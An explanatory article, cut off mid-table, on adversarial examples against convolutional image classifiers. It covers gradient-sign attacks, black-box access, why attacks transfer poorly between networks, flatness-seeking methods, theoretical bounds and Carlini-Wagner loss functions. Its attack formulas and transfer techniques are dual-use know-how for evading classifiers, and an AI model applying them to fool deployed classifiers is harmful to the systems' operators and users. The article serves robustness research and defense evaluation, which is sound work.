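# Loss functions and the transfer of adversarial attacks on convolutional networks in black-box settings

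## Adversarial examples, convolutional networks and black-box access

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. In images, the alteration is often too faint for a person to notice. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) started with a photograph of a panda that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly, and shifted each pixel value by 0.007 on the network's numerical scale. GoogLeNet then labelled the picture a gibbon with high confidence.

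*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces early adversarial examples to spam filters in 2004 and dates their discovery in deep image classifiers to 2013. It distinguishes evasion attacks, which alter the inputs of a finished model, from poisoning attacks, which target the training process. NIST (2026) released a draft successor centred on AI agents on November 9, but the 2025 edition is the latest final version.

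To make an adversarial example, an attacker must decide whether to raise or lower each of many thousands of pixel values. An attacker who has the weights of the network under attack, the target, can calculate these changes. Without the weights, the attacker must either calculate them on a surrogate network, which often produces an example that doesn't fool the target, or infer them from the target's outputs. Both methods optimize a loss, a numerical measure of the attack's success, and the choice of loss matters a good deal.

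### From pixels to a loss

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. In the usual 8-bit encoding, each is a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers often divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1.

A convolutional network passes this block through a stack of layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters, which are grids of learned weights, across the image. At each position it multiplies the filter's weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern, so each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. The network then usually sets negative sums to zero and, at some layers, shrinks the maps by pooling, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small region. Later layers apply the same operations to the maps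 from earlier ones, and these maps are the network's features. In the design that Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) teach at Stanford in *Lecture 5*, convolution and pooling extract features while keeping the image's two-dimensional layout, and fully connected layers at the end turn the features into one score per class.

These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

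pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A classifier with three classes, cat, dog and fox, might give a photograph of a cat the logits 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 23.80, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so the logits 13, 11 and 10 would give the same result. Some attacks use a margin loss, which acts on the gap directly.

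Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability given to a chosen class:

J(x, y) = −log p(y | x)

The loss is −log 0.844 = 0.17 for the true class, cat, 2.17 for dog and 3.17 for fox. Training adjusts the weights to make the loss on the true class small, whereas an attacker wants it to be large. If a small change to the photograph moves the logits to 1.5, 2.0 and 0.2, the loss on the true class rises to 1.07. The probability of cat falls to 0.34, and the classifier predicts "dog", which now has a probability of 0.56.

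### The gradient at the input

Stanford CS231n's course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks* describe the whole network, from raw pixels to class scores, as a single differentiable function. An attacker can therefore use calculus to work out which way to change the input. Back-propagation starts from the loss and applies the chain rule backwards through the layers. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to each logit is the probability of that class, minus 1 for the chosen class. In the example, the derivatives are −0.156 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for fox, so the loss rises if the cat logit falls or either of the others grows. Back-propagation then carries these derivatives back through the fully connected layers and the feature maps.

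During training, backpropagation computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. An attacker holds the weights fixed and extends the chain rule to the pixels. This produces a gradient with the same shape as the image, in which each of the 150,528 numbers is the rate at which the loss changes as the corresponding image value increases.

Each of those rates may be tiny, say 0.001 in size on the 0-to-1 scale. Moving one value by 1/255, the smallest step an 8-bit image allows, would then barely change the loss, but moving every value by 1/255 in the direction that raises the loss would increase it by about 150,528 × 0.001 / 255 = 0.59. For the cat photograph, this takes the loss from 0.17 to 0.76 and the cat's probability from 84% to 47%. Random noise of the same size would change the loss by only about 0.0015, because the increases and decreases nearly cancel.

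Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist because deep networks are close to linear. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by ε can change the output by εmn, which grows with n even when ε is fixed. Near-linearity may not be the only cause, and Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible one, that networks rely on features that do not match human perception.

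### Measuring the change

An attacker who could repaint the image would have no problem to solve, so the change needs a limit, and the limit needs a measure. Write δ for the list of changes to all the pixel values. Two norms do most of the work:

L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

L-infinity: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

The L2 norm is ordinary distance and combines all the changes. The L-infinity norm, or max norm, measures only the largest change. Changing one value from 0 to 1 gives 1 under both norms. Changing all 150,528 values by 0.063 gives 0.063 under L-infinity but about 24 under L2.

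A perturbation budget, written ε, is a fixed ceiling on one of these norms. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, follow common practice and set it at 16/255 under L-infinity. In 8-bit terms, a pixel value of 120 may end up anywhere from 104 to 136, and a value of 250 anywhere from 234 to 255, the maximum. Every value in the image may change by the full 16 at once. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, had earlier tried budgets from 2 to 128 and kept to 16 or less in their later experiments, reasoning that people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all. Some other attacks set no ceiling and instead add a distortion penalty to the objective, scaled by a penalty weight.

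### Three attacks that follow the sign of the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced along with their linear explanation, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel value by the full budget ε, up where the gradient of the loss is positive and down where it is negative. If the loss were linear in the pixels, no other change within an L-infinity budget could raise it more. Under an L2 budget, the best step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to length ε. The method needs one pass of back-propagation. With a budget of 0.1 on preprocessed images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it raised a convolutional network's error rate to 87%.

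Real networks bend, though, and a gradient computed at the original image becomes a poor guide some way off. Kurakin and colleagues therefore repeated the step, in what they called the basic iterative method and most later papers call I-FGSM:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)) ), starting from x₀ = x

The iterative attack takes many small steps of size α, recomputes the gradient after each, and clips every pixel value to stay within ε of the original and inside the valid range. The experiments used a step size of one 8-bit level, and twenty steps when ε was 16.

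The momentum version, MI-FGSM, comes from Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁), starting from g₀ = 0 and x₀ = x

MI-FGSM takes each step along a running total of past gradients, so that a single unusual gradient does not redirect the search. The factor μ reduces the weight of older gradients. Each gradient is divided by its L1 norm, the sum of its absolute values, to put the gradients from different steps on the same scale. With a step size of α = ε/T over T steps, the perturbation stays within the budget ε. With μ = 0, the method reduces to I-FGSM.

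Iterative attacks succeed much more often than single-step ones when the attacker has the network's gradients. Dong and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a convolutional classifier trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, and measured the attack success rate, the share of attacked images that the network mislabels. The single-step FGSM reached 72.3%, and the iterative I-FGSM and MI-FGSM both reached 100%. The momentum in MI-FGSM helps when the adversarial example has to fool a different network.

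All three formulas describe untargeted attacks, which raise the loss on the true class and count any wrong label as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance and lowers the cross-entropy for that label, so the plus sign before α becomes a minus. In the three-class example, an attacker who wants "fox" would start from a loss of 3.17 and try to bring it near zero.

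ImageNet has so many similar classes that an untargeted attack may only turn one breed of sled dog into another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, which produces errors as serious as labelling a dog an airplane. Targeted attacks tend to need more computation, and Wang and colleagues' benchmark allows 300 steps for a targeted attack but 10 for an untargeted one.

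### What the attacker can reach

Every formula so far contains ∇ₓJ, and computing it exactly takes the network's weights. Attackers may have much less than that.

| What the attacker gets from the target | Usual name | Where the direction comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, and so exact gradients | White-box | Back-propagation through the target |
| Logits or probabilities for each query | Score-based | Trial changes, compared by the scores that come back |
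| Only the top label for each query | Decision-based | A search along the boundary where the label flips |
| Nothing, not even queries | Transfer-based | Back-propagation through a surrogate network |

The lower three rows are all black-box attacks. In NIST's terminology, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system but may have query access, which means being able to submit inputs and receive predictions. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

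Scores are far more useful to an attacker than labels. If a small change to an image lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.84 to 0.60, the label is still "cat", so only an attacker who receives scores can tell that the change helped.

Even with scores, naively estimating the gradient at one image by nudging each of its 150,528 values up and then down would take 301,056 queries for a single step. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries in all.

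The bottom row is a simplification, because some attackers query the target to train the surrogate before attacking by transfer. Dong and colleagues considered that approach impractical at the scale of ImageNet because it requires so many queries, and they studied attacks that use no queries.

An attacker may be unable to back-propagate through the target because the classifier runs on a company's servers, behind an interface that returns only predictions, or because it is part of a product whose maker does not release the weights. Kurakin and colleagues attacked an image-recognition app for phones without access to its model. They printed an altered picture of a washing machine and pointed the phone's camera at it, and the app misclassified it.

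The obstacle may also lie outside the network, in a step that has no useful derivative. When numbers are rounded to whole numbers, for example, the output stays flat and then jumps, so the derivative is zero wherever it exists. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, list "shattered gradients" as the standard name for gradients that such operations make hard to compute exactly. A camera is a more extreme case. In their main experiments, Kurakin and colleagues had all the weights of Inception v3, but they printed the altered images on an office printer and photographed them with a hand-held phone before giving them to the network. They treated this process as a black box and ignored it when computing the attack, and a large fraction of the adversarial examples still worked.

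Criminals do not seem to rely on these methods much. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimization.

Defenders have the most use for strong attacks because they need to know how a classifier behaves under the worst input before they deploy it. Weak tests have repeatedly misled them. Vassilev and colleagues report that one team bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another circumvented thirteen published defenses. Attacks also provide training data. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits on FGSM examples with their correct labels, its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

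Black-box attacks can reveal weaknesses that white-box attacks miss. Some defenses use gradient masking, which leaves the network without meaningful gradients for an attacker to follow. I-FGSM then fails and the network looks robust, although adversarial examples may still exist close to every image. An attack computed on a surrogate can still find these examples because it doesn't use the masked gradients.

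## Why attacks made on one network fail on another

An attack that fools its surrogate on almost every image may fool other networks on very few. The benchmark that Wang and colleagues released in February 2026 measures this gap for dozens of attacks under the same settings. It uses 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs, resized to 224 by 224 pixels, and the surrogate is normally ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers. As noted earlier, the budget is 16/255, with at most 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones.

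The benchmark covers eight standard networks. Four are convolutional (ResNet-50 itself, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3). The other four (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin) are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how much information each patch should take from the others. The benchmark also includes five defenses, such as training on adversarial examples and cleaning the image before classification.

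The table gives untargeted success rates in percent for seven attacks, all computed on ResNet-50. Unlike the three sign attacks described earlier, VMI-FGSM, RAP, PGN and MEF also use gradients from points near the current image.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 48.2 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 33.6 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
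| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6 | 70.8 | 66.9 | 57.3 | 31.9 | 53.5 |
| RAP | 99.9 | 87.8 | 85.9 | 63.0 | 23.8 | 53.7 |
| PGN | 98.7 | 88.7 | 86.3 | 85.5 | 50.1 | 73.6 |
| MEF | 99.3 | 95.3 | 94.1 | 91.4 | 68.4 | 88.3 |

I-FGSM fools the surrogate, ResNet-50, on 99.6% of images, but it fools VGG-16 on only 36.5%, Inception-v3 on 17.7% and ViT on 7.5%. The single-step FGSM fools ResNet-50 on only 49.2% of images, yet it beats I-FGSM on every other network in the table. Success on the surrogate is therefore a poor guide to transfer. Six of the seven attacks score above 98% on ResNet-50, but their success rates on ViT range from 7.5% to 68.4%.

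FGSM even has a higher success rate on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, which is possible because the rate counts all 1,000 images. VGG-16 must have mislabeled at least 54 attacked images that ResNet-50 labeled correctly, though it may mislabel some of those photographs without any attack. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines a narrower measure, the fooling rate, which is the share of examples that fool the target among those that fool the surrogate.

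### Gradients that point in different directions

The simplest explanation of failed transfer needs only the slope of the target's loss at the original image. Write g for the target's gradient there and ĝ for the surrogate's. For a small change δ, the target's loss is roughly

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ · g

where δ · g multiplies each pixel change by the matching entry of the gradient and adds up the products. An attacker with an L2 budget ε who has only the surrogate takes the step δ = ε ĝ / ‖ĝ‖₂. Substituting it gives the rise in the target's loss:

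Δℓ ≈ ε ‖g‖₂ cos θ, with cos θ = ĝ · g / (‖ĝ‖₂ ‖g‖₂)

Here θ is the angle between the two gradients. When the attack uses the target's own gradient, cos θ is 1 and the loss rises by ε‖g‖₂, so cos θ is the fraction of the white-box effect that transfers to another network. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis et al., 2018) derives this result and uses it to explain why earlier researchers had found that the cosine correlates with how well attacks transfer.

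The cat photograph from the three-class example starts with a loss of 0.17 and a cat probability of 84%. Suppose the target's gradient has length 0.5 and the L2 budget is 4, which changes each pixel value by less than three 8-bit levels if spread evenly. A white-box attack then raises the loss by 2.0, and the cat probability falls to 11%. If the cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients is 0.8, the transferred attack raises the loss by 1.6 and the probability falls to 17%. One of the other two classes must now be more probable, so the attack succeeds. With a cosine of 0.1, the loss rises by only 0.2, the probability is still 69%, and the target still labels the picture a cat. Raising the loss by 1.6 with this surrogate would require a budget of 32.

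Attacks that follow the sign of the gradient transfer better when the gradients of the two networks have the same sign for more pixel values, because the sign determines whether the attack raises or lowers a value. If all entries of both gradients are equally large, a cosine of 0.8 between the gradients means that 90% of the signs match, and a cosine of 0.1 means that 55% do. The one-level change that raised the cat photograph's loss by 0.59 with the attacked network's own gradient would raise it by 0.47 at a cosine of 0.8 and by 0.06 at a cosine of 0.1.

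Demontis and colleagues tested the idea on small classifiers. In one experiment, the classifiers had to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. The researchers trained the targets on 5,900 images and the surrogates on 5,900 different ones, without querying the targets, and repeated the experiment ten times. The classifiers included support vector machines, logistic regression, random forests and fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 50 units. Each was trained once with weak and once with strong regularization, a constraint that favours simpler functions.

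When the surrogate's and target's gradients were better aligned, their perturbations were more similar and the transferred attack's error rate was closer to that of a white-box attack. The strongly regularized classifiers made better surrogates on average, even when trained on only 20% of the surrogate training data.

Demontis and colleagues connect this to the variability of the loss. For a given attack point, they define it as the variance of the surrogate's loss across different training sets drawn from the same source:

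V = E[ℓ²] − (E[ℓ])²

If V is large, retraining the surrogate on fresh data would move the peaks of its loss, so an attack that reached one of the old peaks may have relied on a chance feature of the training set. The complex surrogates had higher variability, and attacks made on them transferred worse. As targets, however, the complex classifiers were more vulnerable than simple ones of the same type because their gradients were larger (‖g‖₂ in the formula above).

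A second experiment, on Android malware, confirmed the main findings. The attacker could add up to 30 features to each malicious app but could not remove any, so that the app would still work.

Attacks on the digits transferred easily to random forests, which is hard for the theory to explain because these sets of decision trees have no useful gradient for a surrogate to align with. Demontis and colleagues found a tree that separated 8 from 9 by whether one pixel value exceeded 0.002, and an attack had raised that value from 0 to 0.028. Random forests were much more robust to the malware attack, which changed only a few features.

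None of these evasion experiments involved a convolutional network. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) had already measured gradient alignment on large convolutional networks in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They used 100 ImageNet photographs that five networks (three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) all labelled correctly. The average cosine between two networks' gradients was only 0.01 to 0.04. This is more alignment than chance would produce, since two random directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in absolute value. But under the first-order formula, a transferred attack would still keep only 1% to 4% of its white-box effect.

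That prediction is accurate for small changes. Liu and colleagues made untargeted examples with a root-mean-square change of 1.2 to 1.6 on the 0-to-255 scale. The network used to make them misclassified them all, while the other networks still labelled 84% to 100% of them correctly. When the change grew to about 23, the other networks labelled only 5% to 39% correctly, compared with 67% to 86% for random noise of that size. Gradients with cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 at the original image can hardly account for so much transfer, so at larger distortions the gradient at the starting point is at most part of the explanation.

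### Overfitting and sharp maxima

The 2026 benchmark, which includes VGG-16 and ResNet-50 from this older study, reveals a further problem with the first-order argument. FGSM and I-FGSM start from the same gradient of the same surrogate, so they would transfer about equally well if transfer depended only on gradient alignment at the original image.

After the first step, I-FGSM recomputes the gradient nine more times, each time at an image it has already altered. The early gradients reflect the broad slope of the surrogate's loss. Later ones depend increasingly on local curvature, much of which comes from the surrogate's particular weights and has no counterpart in another network. These later steps raise the surrogate's loss but may leave the target's unchanged.

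Wang and colleagues call this overfitting to the surrogate. Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, compare the attack to training a network. The surrogate corresponds to the training data, the adversarial example to the parameters that the optimizer adjusts, and the target to the test data. Like a near-perfect score on a training set, a near-perfect score on the surrogate may not carry over to the target.

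The comparison between I-FGSM and MI-FGSM fits this account. Both attacks use ten steps and fool ResNet-50 almost every time. MI-FGSM adds momentum, which dampens the effect of any single bend, and it fools VGG-16 57.9% of the time, compared with 36.5% for I-FGSM.

Overfitting may not fully explain the difference, though. FGSM changes practically every pixel value by the full 16/255. Under I-FGSM, a value that goes up in six steps and down in four ends only 3.2/255 from where it started. The benchmark caps the largest change but does not equalize the average change across attacks, so some of the advantage of FGSM and MI-FGSM could come from making larger changes on average. Researchers also dispute whether extra steps harm transfer at all, and the answer depends partly on the loss.

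A related explanation is that an attack may end on a sharp peak of the surrogate's loss surface, where a small shift greatly reduces the loss. Near a peak, the loss is roughly h − ½kd², where h is the peak's height, k its curvature and d the distance from it. Suppose that the target's loss surface has the same shape as the surrogate's but is shifted by one unit. An adversarial example at the top of a sharp peak, with h = 6 and k = 10, has a loss of 6 on the surrogate and 1 on the target. At the top of a lower, flatter peak, with h = 4 and k = 1, the loss is 4 on the surrogate and 3.5 on the target. The flatter peak therefore gives the stronger attack on the target, despite its lower loss on the surrogate.

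Several attacks therefore search for flat maxima. RAP, short for reverse adversarial perturbation, maximizes the loss at the worst point in a small neighbourhood:

max over x′ of [ min over n of ℓ(x′ + n) ]

where n is a small shift that tries to undo the attack. PGN penalizes the length of the gradient around the example, and MEF maximizes a worst-case measure of flatness. These attacks fill the last three rows of the table, with rates on VGG-16 of 87.8% to 95.3%.

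*Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024), which introduced MEF, compares nine attacks. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the less the loss varied around an attack's examples, the better those examples transferred, without exception. However, this correlation rests on only nine methods, and methods that flatten the loss also tend to average many gradients, which could improve transfer for other reasons.

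This reasoning also has a gap. An attacker measures flatness by making small changes to the image on one network, but transfer means running the same image on a different network. The two match in the example above only because the target's surface was a shifted copy of the surrogate's. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), which introduced PGN, lists the lack of a theoretical link between flatness and transfer among its limitations. According to *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), some flat regions are deceptive and still leave the example overfitted to the surrogate. The paper's remedy is to consider how both the loss and the gradient change around the example.

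Seeking flatter regions of the loss surface can also weaken an attack. Niu and colleagues plotted loss surfaces and found that PGN reached flatter regions but lower peaks than plain random sampling around the image. They attribute this to averaging gradients from unrelated random points, and their own method takes each sample in the direction of the previous sample's gradient.

Another response is to vary the surrogate during the attack. In *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) temporarily adjust the surrogate's weights while computing the perturbation, to keep it from overfitting to one set of weights. They report a 26.2% gain in attack success across ten target networks.

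### Why a chosen label rarely carries over

An untargeted attack succeeds if it moves the image in any direction out of the region that the target network labels correctly. A targeted attack transfers only if the surrogate and target networks also assign the same wrong label to the region the image enters, and Liu and colleagues showed that they seldom do.

Each of the 100 photographs had a target label, picked by hand, with a very different meaning from its true one. A separate optimization was run against each of the five networks, using cross-entropy for the target label. Every example received that label from the network it was optimized against, but the other four networks gave it to only 0% to 4% of the examples. Larger distortions did not help, and even when the target label only had to be among the five highest-scoring classes, the share did not exceed 10% for any pair of networks.

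One study mapped how five networks labeled altered versions of a photograph of an anemone fish. It changed the photograph along VGG-16's gradient on one axis and along a random perpendicular direction on the other. The regions with the correct label had closely matching outlines in all five networks. Farther out, the labels differed, even among the three ResNets. Each network assigned at most 21 of its 1,000 labels across the whole map, so at least 97.9% of possible target labels never appeared. This helps explain why targeted single-step attacks, which search along one line, failed even on the network whose gradient they used.

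The map also showed a small hole in VGG-16's correct region, close to the original image. An example inside this hole fools VGG-16 with very little distortion but fools none of the other networks, since their regions have no such hole. The map covers only one photograph and one plane, but the networks disagreed in a similar way across the whole set. When an image from an untargeted attack on VGG-16 fooled both networks of a pair, the two gave the same wrong label in only 13% to 35% of cases, depending on the pair.

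The same pattern appeared on Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose networks and training data the attackers did not know. Of the targeted examples made on VGG-16, 57% led the service to return labels unrelated to the true one. By the researchers' judgement, only 2% led it to return a label close to the one the attackers chose.

Targeted transfer has improved a great deal since 2016, which suggests that the near-zero rates reported then were due as much to the attacks as to the networks. Liu and colleagues had already raised the rates by attacking several surrogates together. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows how much the choice of attack matters even when ResNet-50 is the only surrogate. SU, which optimizes the full image together with a random crop of it, makes ResNet-50 output the chosen label on 100% of images, but succeeds on only 6.2% with VGG-16 and 0.9% with ViT. L2T, which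 learns a suitable combination of image transformations at each step, reaches 80.5% on VGG-16 and 41.5% on ViT.

### Shared features or neighbouring boundaries

Some attacks transfer even though networks differ so much in their gradients and in the wrong labels they assign. Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed that this happens because perturbations line up with the weights of nearly linear models, which learn similar weights for the same task. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks trained on ImageNet were nearly perpendicular, and took this as evidence that the explanation does not hold for those networks.

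Geometric accounts focus instead on decision boundaries, the surfaces where a network's label changes. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) measured how many independent directions lead to examples that fool two networks at once. For two fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits, these directions spanned 25 dimensions. On average, an image was also farther from one network's boundary than the two networks' boundaries were from each other in the same direction. A perturbation that goes slightly past the first boundary will therefore often cross the second. This fits the matching outlines on the anemone-fish map and also explains how large perturbations can transfer when the gradients at the starting point barely overlap.

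Geometry does not explain how separately trained networks come to have this arrangement. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes it to non-robust features, which are patterns in images that help predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. People do not notice these patterns, but a network trained only for accuracy can improve its predictions by using them. Two networks trained on separate samples of the same kind of data will learn many of the same patterns, and an attack that reverses a shared pattern fools both. The attack fails on the second network if it reverses patterns that only the surrogate uses.

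The paper supports this by training networks on altered images. Only non-robust features were useful for classifying both these images and ordinary ones. After this training, some architectures classified ordinary test images more accurately than others, and adversarial examples also transferred more often to standard networks with those architectures. This is hard to explain if adversarial directions are meaningless accidents of each network.

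*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) adds that robust and non-robust features are entangled, so perturbations that look like noise are still related to features with a recognizable meaning. It uses this relationship to build targeted adversarial examples that transfer well, which would be surprising if the networks' non-robust features were unrelated to what the classes look like.

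The two accounts are largely compatible, since shared features would produce neighbouring boundaries. They differ over cases such as the hole in VGG-16's correct region. A defect that only one network has looks much more like a bug than a useful pattern in the data, though its existence doesn't contradict the features account. An iterative attack with a small step could easily find such a defect, because it only has to reach the nearest point that the surrogate misclassifies. If so, transferable and non-transferable examples may have different causes, and a better attack would avoid producing non-transferable ones.

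Under either account, attacks can fail to transfer. I-FGSM attacks computed on another network fool ViT on only 7.5% of the benchmark's images, although attacks computed on ViT itself fool it on up to 100%. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* considers the hypothesis that attacks transfer between any two models that are accurate at the same task and easy to attack, and this result is a counterexample.

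### Bounds on transfer and what they assume

Later work tries to turn these explanations into guarantees. In *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) treat surrogates and targets as random draws from two probability distributions over networks. They prove an upper bound on an adversarial example's expected failure on the targets. The bound has three parts: the example's failure on the surrogates used, the sharpness of the loss around the example, and the discrepancy between the two distributions.

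Their starting point is a standard result about learning from samples, the PAC-Bayes theorem. It bounds the gap between average loss on n sampled cases and expected loss on new ones. With probability 1 − δ (here a chance of error, not a change to the image), the gap is at most

√( (KL + log(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) )

where KL measures how far the solution has moved from what one would have assumed before seeing the sample. In an attack the sampled cases are surrogate networks, and attackers have few of them. With four surrogates, KL = 1 and δ = 0.05, the permitted gap is 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is almost no guarantee. With one surrogate the denominator is zero, and the theorem gives no limit.

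The theorem also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. Zheng and colleagues point out that a ResNet-50 surrogate and a ViT target violate this assumption, since they differ in architecture and training even if they share a dataset. Their bound includes a discrepancy term to account for this difference. An attacker who knows nothing about the target cannot compute that term, so the bound is more useful for explaining which factors matter than for predicting whether a given attack will work.

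Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, give a bound with gradient alignment in it. For a surrogate F and a target G, the probability that an untargeted attack fools both is at most

ξ_F / D_F + ξ_G / D_G, with D = m − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − σε²

For each network, ξ is the average loss on ordinary images, m is the smallest loss that any wrong label can have, B is the maximum length of the loss gradient, and σ is the maximum curvature of the loss. S is the highest cosine similarity between the two networks' gradients on any image. The bound requires smooth losses, bounded gradients and an L2 budget ε small enough to keep both denominators positive.

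That last condition is hard to meet. A change of 16/255 to every pixel value, the most the benchmark allows, has an L2 length of about 24, so the curvature term alone is at least 576σ. With m = 3, the bound applies only if the curvature σ is below about 0.005.

Zimmer and Karame conclude from their analysis that less smooth targets resist transfer better. The formula alone does not establish this. With m = 3, B = 1, ε = 0.5, σ = 2 and ξ = 0.1 for both networks, lowering S from 0.8 to 0.1 reduces the bound only from 0.131 to 0.123. If the target's curvature doubles at the same time, the bound rises to 0.150. The conclusion depends on their further argument that a less smooth target has gradients less like the surrogate's, and on experiments.

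Experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet support this. Training the target network with a lower learning rate, which makes it less smooth, improved its robustness to transferred attacks by up to 64%. For attacks that query the target, a higher learning rate improved robustness instead, by up to 28%.

This seems to contradict Demontis and colleagues, who found simpler and smoother targets harder to fool. The two findings could both fit the first-order formula, in which the rise in loss is the product of gradient length and alignment. Smoothing a target protects it by shortening its gradient, but may also expose it by aligning that gradient more closely with a smooth surrogate's. The shorter gradient may have mattered more for the small digit classifiers, and the closer alignment for the larger image networks.

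## The attack objective with its loss, distortion penalty and weight

The final input that an attack produces on its surrogate depends on how it balances getting a wrong label against keeping the change small, since improving one usually worsens the other. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024), which compares 102 attack implementations, sorts gradient-based attacks into two families by how they handle this conflict.

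FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM are fixed-budget attacks, which raise the loss as far as they can within the perturbation budget:

maximize J(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A minimum-norm attack insists on the mistake and looks for the smallest change that causes it:

minimize ‖δ‖ subject to the network giving x + δ a wrong label

The second problem is harder. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, point out that a limit on ‖δ‖ involves only the change itself, so an attack that oversteps it can shrink δ and carry on. No such simple repair exists for a requirement on the network's prediction. The label also has no useful gradient. The usual way out is to replace the requirement with a second term in the objective:

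minimize D(δ) + c · f(x + δ)

Here D is the distortion penalty, often the squared L2 norm, f is an attack loss that falls as the attack nears success, and c is the penalty weight.

An image that minimizes the weighted sum for a given c also solves the fixed-budget problem with ε equal to that image's distortion. If another image had a lower attack loss with the same or less distortion, its weighted sum would be lower too. But the attacker learns which ε corresponds to a given c only after running the attack, and this ε differs from image to image.

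### From cross-entropy to the logit gap

The penalized form goes back to the paper that reported adversarial examples in deep image classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted the closest image to which a network would give a chosen label l. They approximated it by solving

minimize c‖r‖ + J(x + r, l)

where r is the change and J the cross-entropy for the chosen label. Their solver, L-BFGS, is a general-purpose optimizer that estimates curvature from past gradients. They ran it with different values of c to find a suitable one. On the ImageNet classifier AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two 8-bit levels.

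The paper describes this as a search for the smallest c that succeeds, which looks like a mistake. Here c multiplies the distance, so a smaller c penalizes distortion less and makes success easier. The least distorted example therefore comes from the largest c that still works. The description would be right if c multiplied the loss instead. Dividing the whole objective by c turns one form into the other, so a weight of 10 in one corresponds to 0.1 in the other.

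In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) multiplied the loss by c and compared seven candidate loss functions. They wanted a function f that is zero or negative exactly when the network gives the image the target label. In the table, p is the probability of the target class and p* is the highest probability among the other classes, while z and z* are the corresponding logits. Softplus(u) = log(1 + eᵘ) is a smooth version of max(u, 0). The last column gives each formula's value for the untouched cat photograph, which has logits of 3, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox, with fox as the target.

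| Loss | Built on | Formula as printed | Value for "fox" |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | Cross-entropy | 1 − J | −2.17 |
| f2 | Probability gap | max(p* − p, 0) | 0.80 |
| f3 | Probability gap | softplus(p* − p) − log 2 | 0.48 |
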